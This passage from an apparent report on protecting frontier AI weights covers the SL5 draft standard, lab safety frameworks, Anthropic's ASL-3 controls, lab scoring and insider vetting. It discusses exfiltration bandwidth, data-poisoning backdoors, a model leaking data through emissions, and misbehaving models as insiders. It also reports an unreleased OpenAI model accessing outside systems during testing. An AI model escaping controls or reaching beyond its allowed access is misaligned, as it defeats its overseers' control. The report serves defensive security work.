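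That is very little for a lab that runs its research on AI agents. A token, the unit of text a model writes, takes roughly 32 bits as plain text, so 12.7 kilobits per second would carry about 400 tokens per second for the whole enclave. Sending out everything written by 10,000 agents, at 50 tokens per second each, would require 16 megabits per second. The draft suggests ways to send less, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out. If 99% of the agents' text stayed inside, 160 kilobits per second would be enough.

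| Outbound limit | Time to copy the whole model | Time to copy a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 16 megabits per second (all the agents' text) | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 160 kilobits per second (1% of the agents' text) | 1.6 years | 58 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second (RAND's 5% a year) | 20 years | 2 years |

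These times assume that the thief uses the entire link without interruption. A real thief would probably have to share it with legitimate traffic, which would slow the theft but help hide it. But each enclave has its own limit, so a thief inside three enclaves that held the same model could take a third of it from each and finish in a third of the time.

The limit is still one of the draft's better ideas, because a lab can measure it and an auditor can test it. The control also calls for regular test attempts to smuggle data out, at a frequency the lab chooses. Task Force staff are experimenting with sending a model's answers out over even narrower serial, optical or audio connections.

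### Rooms built for secrets

The draft's building rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. Every terminal and machine on the SL5 Network must be in a "Red Zone" that meets an applicable subset of these rules. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and it can't have windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit only authorised staff, and they can't bring in phones or other wireless devices. Cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are also banned.

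The rules also cover the signals that electronic equipment gives off, which a nearby receiver may be able to turn back into data. Racks that process covered models need metal enclosures that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Such shielding is usually meant to stop spies, but Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might be able to send messages out of the building by varying its machine's emissions.

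How much of ICD 705 applies depends on what a lab is trying to prevent. A lab that worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys can apply less of it than one that also wants to stop sabotage, theft of algorithmic know-how or a model acting on its own. Two quite different buildings could therefore both meet the draft.

One of the staffing rules looks hard to follow in practice. The Task Force sorts positions into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the top level, which is for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else needs constant supervision by someone at that level. But every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone, including those for ordinary researchers with no access to weights. A lab would have to clear most of its researchers to the custodian level or have custodians supervise them whenever they work at a terminal.

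Cables pose a similar problem. Even encrypted traffic from an enclave must travel through hardened, alarmed conduit once it leaves a Red Zone. Read literally, this rule would require a lab with its data centre in Texas to run such conduit all the way to its San Francisco office. The rule is presumably meant to cover only "nearby connections", since the draft's overview mentions conduit only for those.

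### Chips that keep weights from their own servers

The accelerators that run AI models are normally under the control of a host computer, which can read their memory. Someone who breaks into the host can therefore read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and the draft calls for a strong version in which the accelerator defends itself against its own host:

1. When the accelerator starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware (the chip's built-in software). It then signs a record of what it has loaded, using a key that the factory built into it.
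2. The system that is about to send the weights checks this record, a step called attestation, and sends them in encrypted form.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory before it decrypts the weights and starts work.
4. It encrypts its results before it lets the host read that memory again. Data that moves between accelerators is also encrypted.

Labs cannot yet buy accelerators that do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and check code. They also note that commercial makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. The draft also calls for tamper protection around the parts of the chip where data is briefly unencrypted.

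Signing shows that the lab approved each operation, but an attacker who controls the host might still run approved operations in an order that nobody intended. Operations that are harmless alone could then leak the weights, for example if one copies a block of memory to a new place and another exports whatever is there. The accelerator might prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. A lab could also combine many operations into larger programs and verify that none of these programs can leak data. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

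All this takes years because a chip maker has to include the security features before it sends a design to the factory. A chip for a 2028 data centre may well be in design already, and the authors are unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time. This approach also requires great trust in the manufacturer. Anyone who stole its signing key could produce malicious firmware that every accelerator would accept, and attestation would detect it only if the lab kept its own list of approved versions.

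The draft hardly covers weights that have left the lab's buildings, but other work does. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a scheme that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. A lab gives a customer or host an encrypted copy of a model. A key broker releases the decryption key only after the receiving machine proves that its hardware and software match conditions the lab has signed. The lab can withdraw access later.

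OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs in a single ordinary program with made-up hardware certificates and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not any chip. More fundamentally, Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. Researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind on confidential computing hardware. A host with the chips in its own building has plenty of time to try one, so the scheme makes most sense with hosts the lab already mostly trusts.

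Demand for better hardware is fairly strong. The ranking in *AI Security Priorities*, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, puts confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. The SL5 draft has no such module, and the Task Force has so far built its design around network isolation, RAND's other option for SL5.

### Controls on suppliers

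The draft treats chips and training data as the same kind of problem because both come from outside the lab and either can contain a hidden attack.

| Measure | What the lab must do | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Keep a list of direct suppliers graded by importance, and assess all suppliers continuously against one baseline | What counts as a pass |
| Diverse sources | Avoid depending on a single supplier for critical parts where feasible | What to do instead when there is only one good supplier |
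| Flow-down | Make suppliers impose the same requirements on their own suppliers, and look into companies further up the chain | How to verify this several companies away |
| Screening of outside developers | Give outside developers a sensitivity level and vet them to match | Whether suppliers will agree |
| Acceptance tests of chips | Test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, attestation works and the chip rejects unsigned firmware | The size of the sample |
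| Quarantine of external data | Hold all outside data in physically separate systems until it passes screening | How strict the screening should be |

Ten of the draft's controls mainly refer the reader to NIST SP 800-161, an existing guide to supply-chain risk, and add a sentence or two. A lab with a competent purchasing department may already do much of what these controls require. The requirements for chips and data are more specific to AI and harder to enforce. A lab cannot easily reduce its reliance on the leading maker of accelerators or control whom that company employs. The draft allows other safeguards where labs have few suppliers to choose from.

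The quarantine is an example of a control limited by unsolved research problems. Suppose a data-labelling firm delivers 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems. The files arrive in a staging area with no direct path to the internal systems, and software scans them for poisoned examples, hidden instructions to AI models and similar attacks. People then review all or a sample of what the software flags. The lab also records which version of the scanner checked each file, so it can rescan old data when the software improves.

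But if the scanner misses an attack, the human reviewers may never see it, because their job is to check the files it flags. In the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which would be 0.25% of this delivery. Thiergart and colleagues accept that today's best detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They sensibly require labs to fund research into better ones, but labs will still be exposed in 2028 if that research hasn't produced a better method by then.

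These measures mostly cover what suppliers send to the lab. They do less to protect information the lab has sent to suppliers, which a break-in like the one at Mercor, a training-data supplier, can expose. Version 0.1 also omits SR-8, the NIST control under which suppliers agree to tell their customers about security failures. NIST includes SR-8 in all three of its baselines, so the finished standard should inherit it.

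### What the draft adds to existing standards

Version 0.1 is an overlay on SP 800-53. It has 43 entries, drawn from 10 of the catalogue's 20 families of controls, compared with about 400 in FedRAMP High. A lab that implemented only what is in the draft would fall far short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary.

The complete SL5 standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for browsing the controls, explains that Impact Level 6 consists of four layered documents. From the bottom up, they are FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 (the control selection for national security systems), an overlay for classified information, and the Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP. Where two of them conflict,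 the later one takes precedence. SL5 would be a fifth layer, with some different choices and some new controls.

| | SP 800-53 high baseline | FedRAMP High | Impact Level 6 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Federal systems where a breach would do severe harm | Cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified federal data | Cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret | A lab's most capable models and its research |
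| Internet connection | Allowed, with controls | Allowed, with controls | None, as it uses a separate classified network | None |
| Outgoing data | Monitoring and filtering | Monitoring and filtering | Monitoring and filtering | Also a hardware limit on each enclave |
| Who approves it | The agency that runs the system | A federal agency, after tests by an outside assessor | The Defense Department | For buildings, the lab's own security chief or site manager |

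The clearest additions are the bandwidth-limited enclaves for model weights, the requirements for accelerators, and the rule that data that could be used to attack an AI model counts as malicious code. Dual authorisation and the use of equipment from different makers are both in the catalogue but in none of NIST's baselines. The building requirements follow the rules for compartmented intelligence, a step above the secret information that Impact Level 6 was written for.

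The draft fills in some of the blanks NIST leaves in its controls only loosely, as with dual authorisation. One of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a top-level custodian, and cryptography should enforce the rule, for instance by splitting a key between them. But each lab chooses which actions need two people, with an "emphasis" on covered models and their keys.

The last row of the table shows the draft's weakest point. The Defense Department does not let a cloud company approve its own service for secret data, but under the draft, a lab's security chief could certify a building while under pressure to open it on time. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions and ask how much private self-certification is worth.

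Version 0.1 includes nothing from the families on staff training and incident response because it covers only measures with long lead times. That is a fair reason to leave out a training course, but it is less convincing for incident response, since a lab cannot quickly assemble an experienced team and an air-gapped network rules out the usual remote help from outside specialists. The family on protecting storage media is also missing, even though staff would carry drives full of weights between data centres under this design. The draft specifies only encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards" for these trips. Impact Level 6 should fill this gap once it is combined with the draft.

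### The cost to research

The draft does not estimate how much SL5 would cost or how much research time would be lost. Some work would clearly slow down. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often change a line of code, run it and look at the result, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon. In an enclave, each new version would first have to pass testing and be signed. People and AI agents on the SL5 Network could search the web or download software packages only through the quarantine.

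The draft could disrupt large training runs more. Labs may want to train one model across several data centres because no single site has enough power or chips, and the machines normally exchange updates constantly. The draft requires each enclave to be in one building and large transfers to be carried on drives. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates by drive once a day. They concede that distributed training may be infeasible under these rules and invite evidence that secure long-distance links are possible.

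Using two encryptors in series also makes the link less reliable. Each one "fails closed", meaning that when it breaks it cuts the connection, which is safer than letting unencrypted data through. A fault in either encryptor therefore takes down the link, and the draft standard does not yet settle how to provide spares.

A lab that accepted all this alone would probably fall behind competitors that did not. The Task Force therefore lets labs prepare for SL5 without switching it on. This lowers the early costs, but shielded buildings and custom chips are expensive even when nobody uses their security features. It also means that a lab might first work under SL5 rules during an emergency. Regular trial runs, with one team following the full rules for a month, would expose many of the problems sooner, but version 0.1 does not require them.

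### Government help and later work

The draft SL5 standard looks to the US government for help with several of the hardest problems. A private company cannot search intelligence files when it vets staff, and the draft expresses doubt that private vetting is enough against a leading state. It also has no settled way to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring it proposes. The NSA's strongest encryptors and the government's trusted chip factories are available only to government bodies and their contractors.

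Others want the government to do more than lend equipment. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the country has the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Government involvement would keep one lab from bearing the cost alone, but it would also give the government considerable influence over whom labs hire and how they work. Labs with many foreign researchers might find that influence harder to accept than the shielding.

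As of early December 2026, no later version of the standard seems to be public. The *SL5 Control Catalog* shows how the standard may develop. It has a baseline and optional extras for labs that make further assumptions. Two of the extras are called "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms", and two are still placeholders. "AI as Insider Threat" would fill an acknowledged gap, since version 0.1 counts a misbehaving model as a kind of insider but has no measures aimed specifically at one.

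Thiergart now leads the work as head of an organisation called Security Level 5. It plans a new version of the standard, guidance on implementing it, and voluntary industry standards developed with NIST and the labs, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a research training programme. The team is also building prototype SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to a profile on the same site, *Lisa Thiergart*. The prototypes could supply the evidence that the draft lacks if the team measures how much the rules slow research and lets skilled attackers try to steal the weights.

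## The labs' own security commitments and certificates

No lab seems to have publicly promised to reach SL5. Labs make their security promises in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and respond if it finds them. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. All but the one from Naver, a South Korean company, include measures to protect model weights.

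Most frameworks rely on if-then rules. The company picks a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must protect that model better against both theft and misuse.

### Which capability triggers which protection

Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

| Company and version | Capabilities of concern | Security promise | Attackers in view |
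|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | At least its existing ASL-3 protections for weapons-related risks, plus security research and closer monitoring | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, insiders without access to weights |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Security controls once a model reaches "High" in any of the three | Not tied to a RAND level |
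| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Recommends SL2 for most misuse risks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that automate it | Those that match the RAND level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | At "high" risk, no release and access for a core team only. At "critical" risk, a halt to development if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Hackers in general |
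| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Enough security to stop theft of critical model information | A motivated non-state attacker |

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to promising protection against states, because its levels include SL4, which is meant to stop a standard state operation. But Google presents these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's security is worth much less if its competitors don't match it.

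*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the April 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to "Critical" capabilities, the tier above High. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during testing. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, with risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and a chapter on security.

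The companies mostly check themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve.

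### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a lab putting its security commitments into practice. Anthropic applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before deciding whether the model needed it. The security half of the standard aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

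The standard's term "most attackers" covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes some important attackers, namely state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks from zero-days.

Anthropic weakened this part of the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. The standard therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal a model, which makes it narrower than RAND's similarly named SL3.

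Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons-related misuse comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions) than through theft. It added that only a few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the model to themselves, but weaker if they post it online, since everyone who downloads it then has an unguarded model.

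In practice, the ASL-3 controls still restrict these insiders. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic described this as one of more than 100 new controls, which also included:

- a rule that staff devices run only approved programs
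- extra review and digital signatures for sensitive code changes, with Claude helping to review the routine ones
- honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal an intruder who touches them

Some of Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which it keeps on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), went further. These included fake model weights as bait, office sweeps for listening devices, and research tools that do not give staff direct access to weights. Anthropic called the plans non-binding.

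Anthropic disclosed some weaknesses in its 2025 report. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as one of its next steps, so there were evidently exceptions. Security and "security-adjacent" staff made up 5.2% of employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the standard anticipated. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings.

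ASL-3 also requires partners that host Claude to have equivalent controls, including multifactor login, audit logs and protection against insiders. A later incident involved data-labelling firms, another kind of supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reports that a few contractors at these firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used the models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks.

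### How the limits on outbound data work

Anthropic regards its limits on outbound data as the most experimental of the ASL-3 controls. The SL5 draft uses the same idea. Security systems can block a transfer that looks unusual. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and did not publish a number. It hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very hard to copy a model before anyone noticed.

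Whether a bandwidth limit works depends on how long the lab takes to detect a theft. Copying a 1-terabyte model in 24 hours requires about 93 megabits per second, so a lab that always catches a theft within a day could set its limit just below that, or at about 9 megabits per second if a tenth of the file is enough to be useful. A thief with three weeks, roughly what the contractors had, could copy the whole model at 4.4 megabits per second. The comparison is loose because misusing a key leaves different traces from transferring weights in bulk, but it shows why a limit does little without fast detection.

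A lab that serves customers must also let a lot of legitimate traffic out. Suppose it writes a million answers at once, at 50 tokens per second each. With 32 bits per token, that is 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to copy out the whole model in 83 minutes. The lab can divide the work among many separate clusters, each with its own smaller limit on outgoing data, or keep a strict limit on every route except the one to customers, though a thief would then try to disguise the weights as answers.

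Anthropic has recently built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights, and the company now signs all of its internal token traffic. The project is mainly meant to detect tampering with a model, and Anthropic reports that the signing has already caught one harmless glitch. In principle, the same check could reject data that no model generated.

### From a promise to pause to a public roadmap

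Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required measures in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic made its largest change to the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

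The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stronger security for the industry than it promises for Anthropic itself. It recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. In the weapons case, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. In the research case, it promises ambitious security projects and closer monitoring of its own AI development. The policy also recommends, but does not promise, controls strong enough to stop a malicious chief executive from misusing the models.

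Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument applies fairly well to weight theft, because a spy who can choose between three comparable models needs to steal only the least protected one. It is weak when one lab is clearly ahead, and Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for that case. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, the company says it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

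Independent checks remain limited. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust gained the power to request a review in April 2026, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust did not use it for the August report. A yearly third-party review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Under the policy, outside reviewers should also be experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities in a network.

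In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) replaces the old requirements with dated goals, which it calls ambitious but does not guarantee. By January 2027, it wants to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. By July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a confidential list of security improvements. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres, as it builds more of its own.

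Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before the deadline for the main security goal. It also believes the industry needs roughly SL4 by that point, but RAND's latest estimate puts Anthropic at or below SL3.

The roadmap includes some of the first practical work on isolated networks at a lab. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company moved the project's first deadline from May to September so that staff could work on more general improvements. The company also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows down real work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes lacked matching physical security, so they test how convenient isolation is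 more than how well it protects.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The delay was for security and alignment reasons, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's current policy does not require a particular security level before training, so the delay appears to have been voluntary. Waiting is expensive and slows a lab down, so it is a better sign of commitment than another written goal. Six weeks is long enough to fix known weaknesses before the new weights exist, but it is a small part of a programme due to run until July.

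### Certificates and what they cover

Anthropic counts its certificates as part of the evidence that it meets ASL-3. The certificates give customers an outside auditor's examination, which the frameworks lack, but mostly of systems other than those the frameworks cover.

| Company | Certificates and reports known by late 2025 | What they cover | Do they reach research systems and unreleased weights? |
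|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 | The ASL-3 report lists them without their scope | Unclear |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and related standards on cloud services and privacy | The interface for developers and business versions of ChatGPT | Not evident |
| Google | SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, FedRAMP High | Google's cloud and office services, including those that offer Gemini | Not evident |
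| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | Services for business customers | Not evident |
| Meta | None that seems to cover its AI models | Not applicable | Not applicable |

CSA STAR Level 2 is a scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which an outside assessor checks a cloud service against the group's own list of controls.

A report on a customer product is still partly relevant to the security of model weights, because the product needs a copy of them to run. An auditor who checks logins to the production servers is also indirectly checking who can reach that copy. But the company may have left its research computers out of scope. To find out, a customer can ask for the system description in the SOC 2 report and the scope statement on the ISO certificate, and check whether either includes the training clusters.

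### Two attempts to score the labs from outside

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well 16 signatories had kept eight such promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator it met, based on what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

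The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Model weight security was the lowest-scoring category, averaging 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero in it. xAI had not signed and received no score.

The weight security score had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access weights. Since 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on all three, at most five can have shown publicly that they had an insider threat programme. If the indicators count equally, the 17% score is about eight of 48 possible points, shared among Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

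These numbers measure disclosure more than security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had not promised to publish this information and may have had good reasons to keep it from attackers. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a zero may mean little for them. The scores also exclude Anthropic's ASL-3 report, which came out five months after the cut-off date.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored labs' promises rather than their reported actions. They assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Information security was part of the risk treatment category.

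Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. In the category that includes security, the median was 21%, and matching the best company on every criterion would also have earned 54%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that phrases such as "may consider" left them free to do almost anything. Anthropic's score predates its 2026 rewrite, which dropped its firm promise to pause but added public goals and regular risk reports.

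Scores like these can show whether a company has made commitments specific enough for outsiders to hold it to, but not whether an intruder would get in. A lab with excellent security would do badly in both studies if it published nothing about it, and a lab with careless administrators could do well if its framework was well written. The scores also reward companies for publishing detail, some of which would help an attacker. Auditors with access could check the sensitive parts in private and publish only their conclusion, which would be much more informative than either score.

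### What RAND wants the government to do

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four approaches the government could take to get labs to adopt stronger security. It draws on a study of seven American compliance regimes, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

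| Approach | Expected security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, set by a new law and enforced by a government body | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for labs that want to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

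The ratings are judgements drawn from other industries rather than measurements. Still, the bottom row should worry anyone who relies on the frameworks, because it is the closest to what the labs were doing when RAND published the study. Mitch and colleagues suggest that government-led rules make sense if policymakers expect frontier AI to pose catastrophic risks, and lighter rules if they don't.

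They say the government could help even without new rules, by working with labs on security standards, sharing intelligence about who is trying to break in, and giving labs more access to its penetration testers and staff vetting programmes. The testers would be especially useful at the top levels of RAND's scale, where labs cannot test their security alone. Under self-regulation, though, the lab would decide whether to invite the testers and which weaknesses to fix. Under the mandatory approach, the government would run its own penetration tests and inspections, impose penalties, and have the power to suspend the operations of a lab that failed to correct serious problems.

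## Vetting and training staff

Penetration tests show whether outsiders can break into a lab, but they don't identify insiders who might steal from it. To manage that risk, a lab has to decide whom to trust with what, keep reviewing those decisions, and teach staff to recognise warning signs.

### The five sensitivity levels

The most detailed public proposal for vetting lab staff is the SL5 Task Force's Sensitivity Levels (SenL) framework of November 2025, which the task force's draft standard incorporates. Under the framework, a lab assigns every position one of five levels, based on the position's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. The lab reviews each level once a year and whenever the job changes significantly.

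SenL-1 is for people with ordinary company accounts, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The draft standard leaves the exact boundaries of the middle levels to the framework document, but the duties at each level roughly indicate who belongs there. For example, SenL-4 staff must acknowledge the rules on two-person approval, so they presumably take part in sensitive operations without having custody of the weights.

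| Level | Screening | What the access agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form | Confidentiality, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Detailed disclosure form | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Two-person rules, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Custodian procedures, restrictions after leaving the company |

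The Task Force calls the form a "Private SF-86", after the questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances fill in. The government's version is more than 100 pages long and covers debts, drug use, past addresses and relatives abroad. A lab would have to check the answers against sources that a private company can lawfully use.

Labs rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13, so over five years a receptionist would be rescreened three times and a weight custodian four. The levels differ more in monitoring. SenL-1 staff get occasional criminal-record checks and account audits, while labs closely observe everything a SenL-5 custodian does on the protected systems. A change of role or a warning sign also triggers a new screening, and the lab can suspend someone's access while it investigates.

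The draft framework supplements vetting with a two-person rule for operations on the weights and a requirement that two authorised people be present in the secured rooms at all times. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Suppose a lab has 20 custodians, a foreign intelligence service has recruited two of them, and the lab draws one pair at random each working day. The two recruits have a 1 in 190 chance of being paired on any given day, but about a 73% chance of being paired at least once in a year of 250 working days. Rotation gives the lab more time to detect them through monitoring, but it would not stop a state willing to wait.

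### How this compares with a government clearance

US federal rules also sort national security jobs into three levels by how much damage the holder could do (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*). A clearance is a separate decision that a particular person may see classified information. To get one, RAND explains, an applicant must need classified information for their work and have a government agency as a sponsor. Applicants must also generally be US citizens. Handling a lab's most valuable secrets does not by itself qualify a researcher for a clearance, because a company's trade secrets are not classified.

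Government investigators can search intelligence files and may require a polygraph test. Lying on the government form is a crime, while someone who lies on a lab's version mostly risks losing the job. The government used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances about every five years, but it has been replacing this with continuous automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. SenL's 13-month cycle is therefore faster than the old government schedule but slower than the new one, though a lab could add continuous checks where the law allows.

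Government vetting also misses people. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. More fundamentally, spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council report, gives the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 honest employees. The example assumes a more accurate polygraph than the council thought likely in practice, but the same arithmetic applies to any screening for something this rare. A lab can use a failed screening as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof.

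### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft at a leading AI company was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The secrets in the case concerned the chips, machines and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. None of the charges involved model weights.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google already had many of the usual controls. It limited sensitive files to staff who needed them, required two-factor login, logged file transfers, and compared login locations with badge scan locations. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement and took security training, when they joined and periodically afterward.

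In May 2022, three years after he joined Google, Ding began copying text from its files into the Notes app on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account in just under a year. He did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, or that by May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai.

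Google first noticed a problem when he uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. An investigator questioned him on 8 December, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He still had access to the network when he resigned on 26 December. Google suspended his access and searched its logs only after learning, three days later, that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. The search revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

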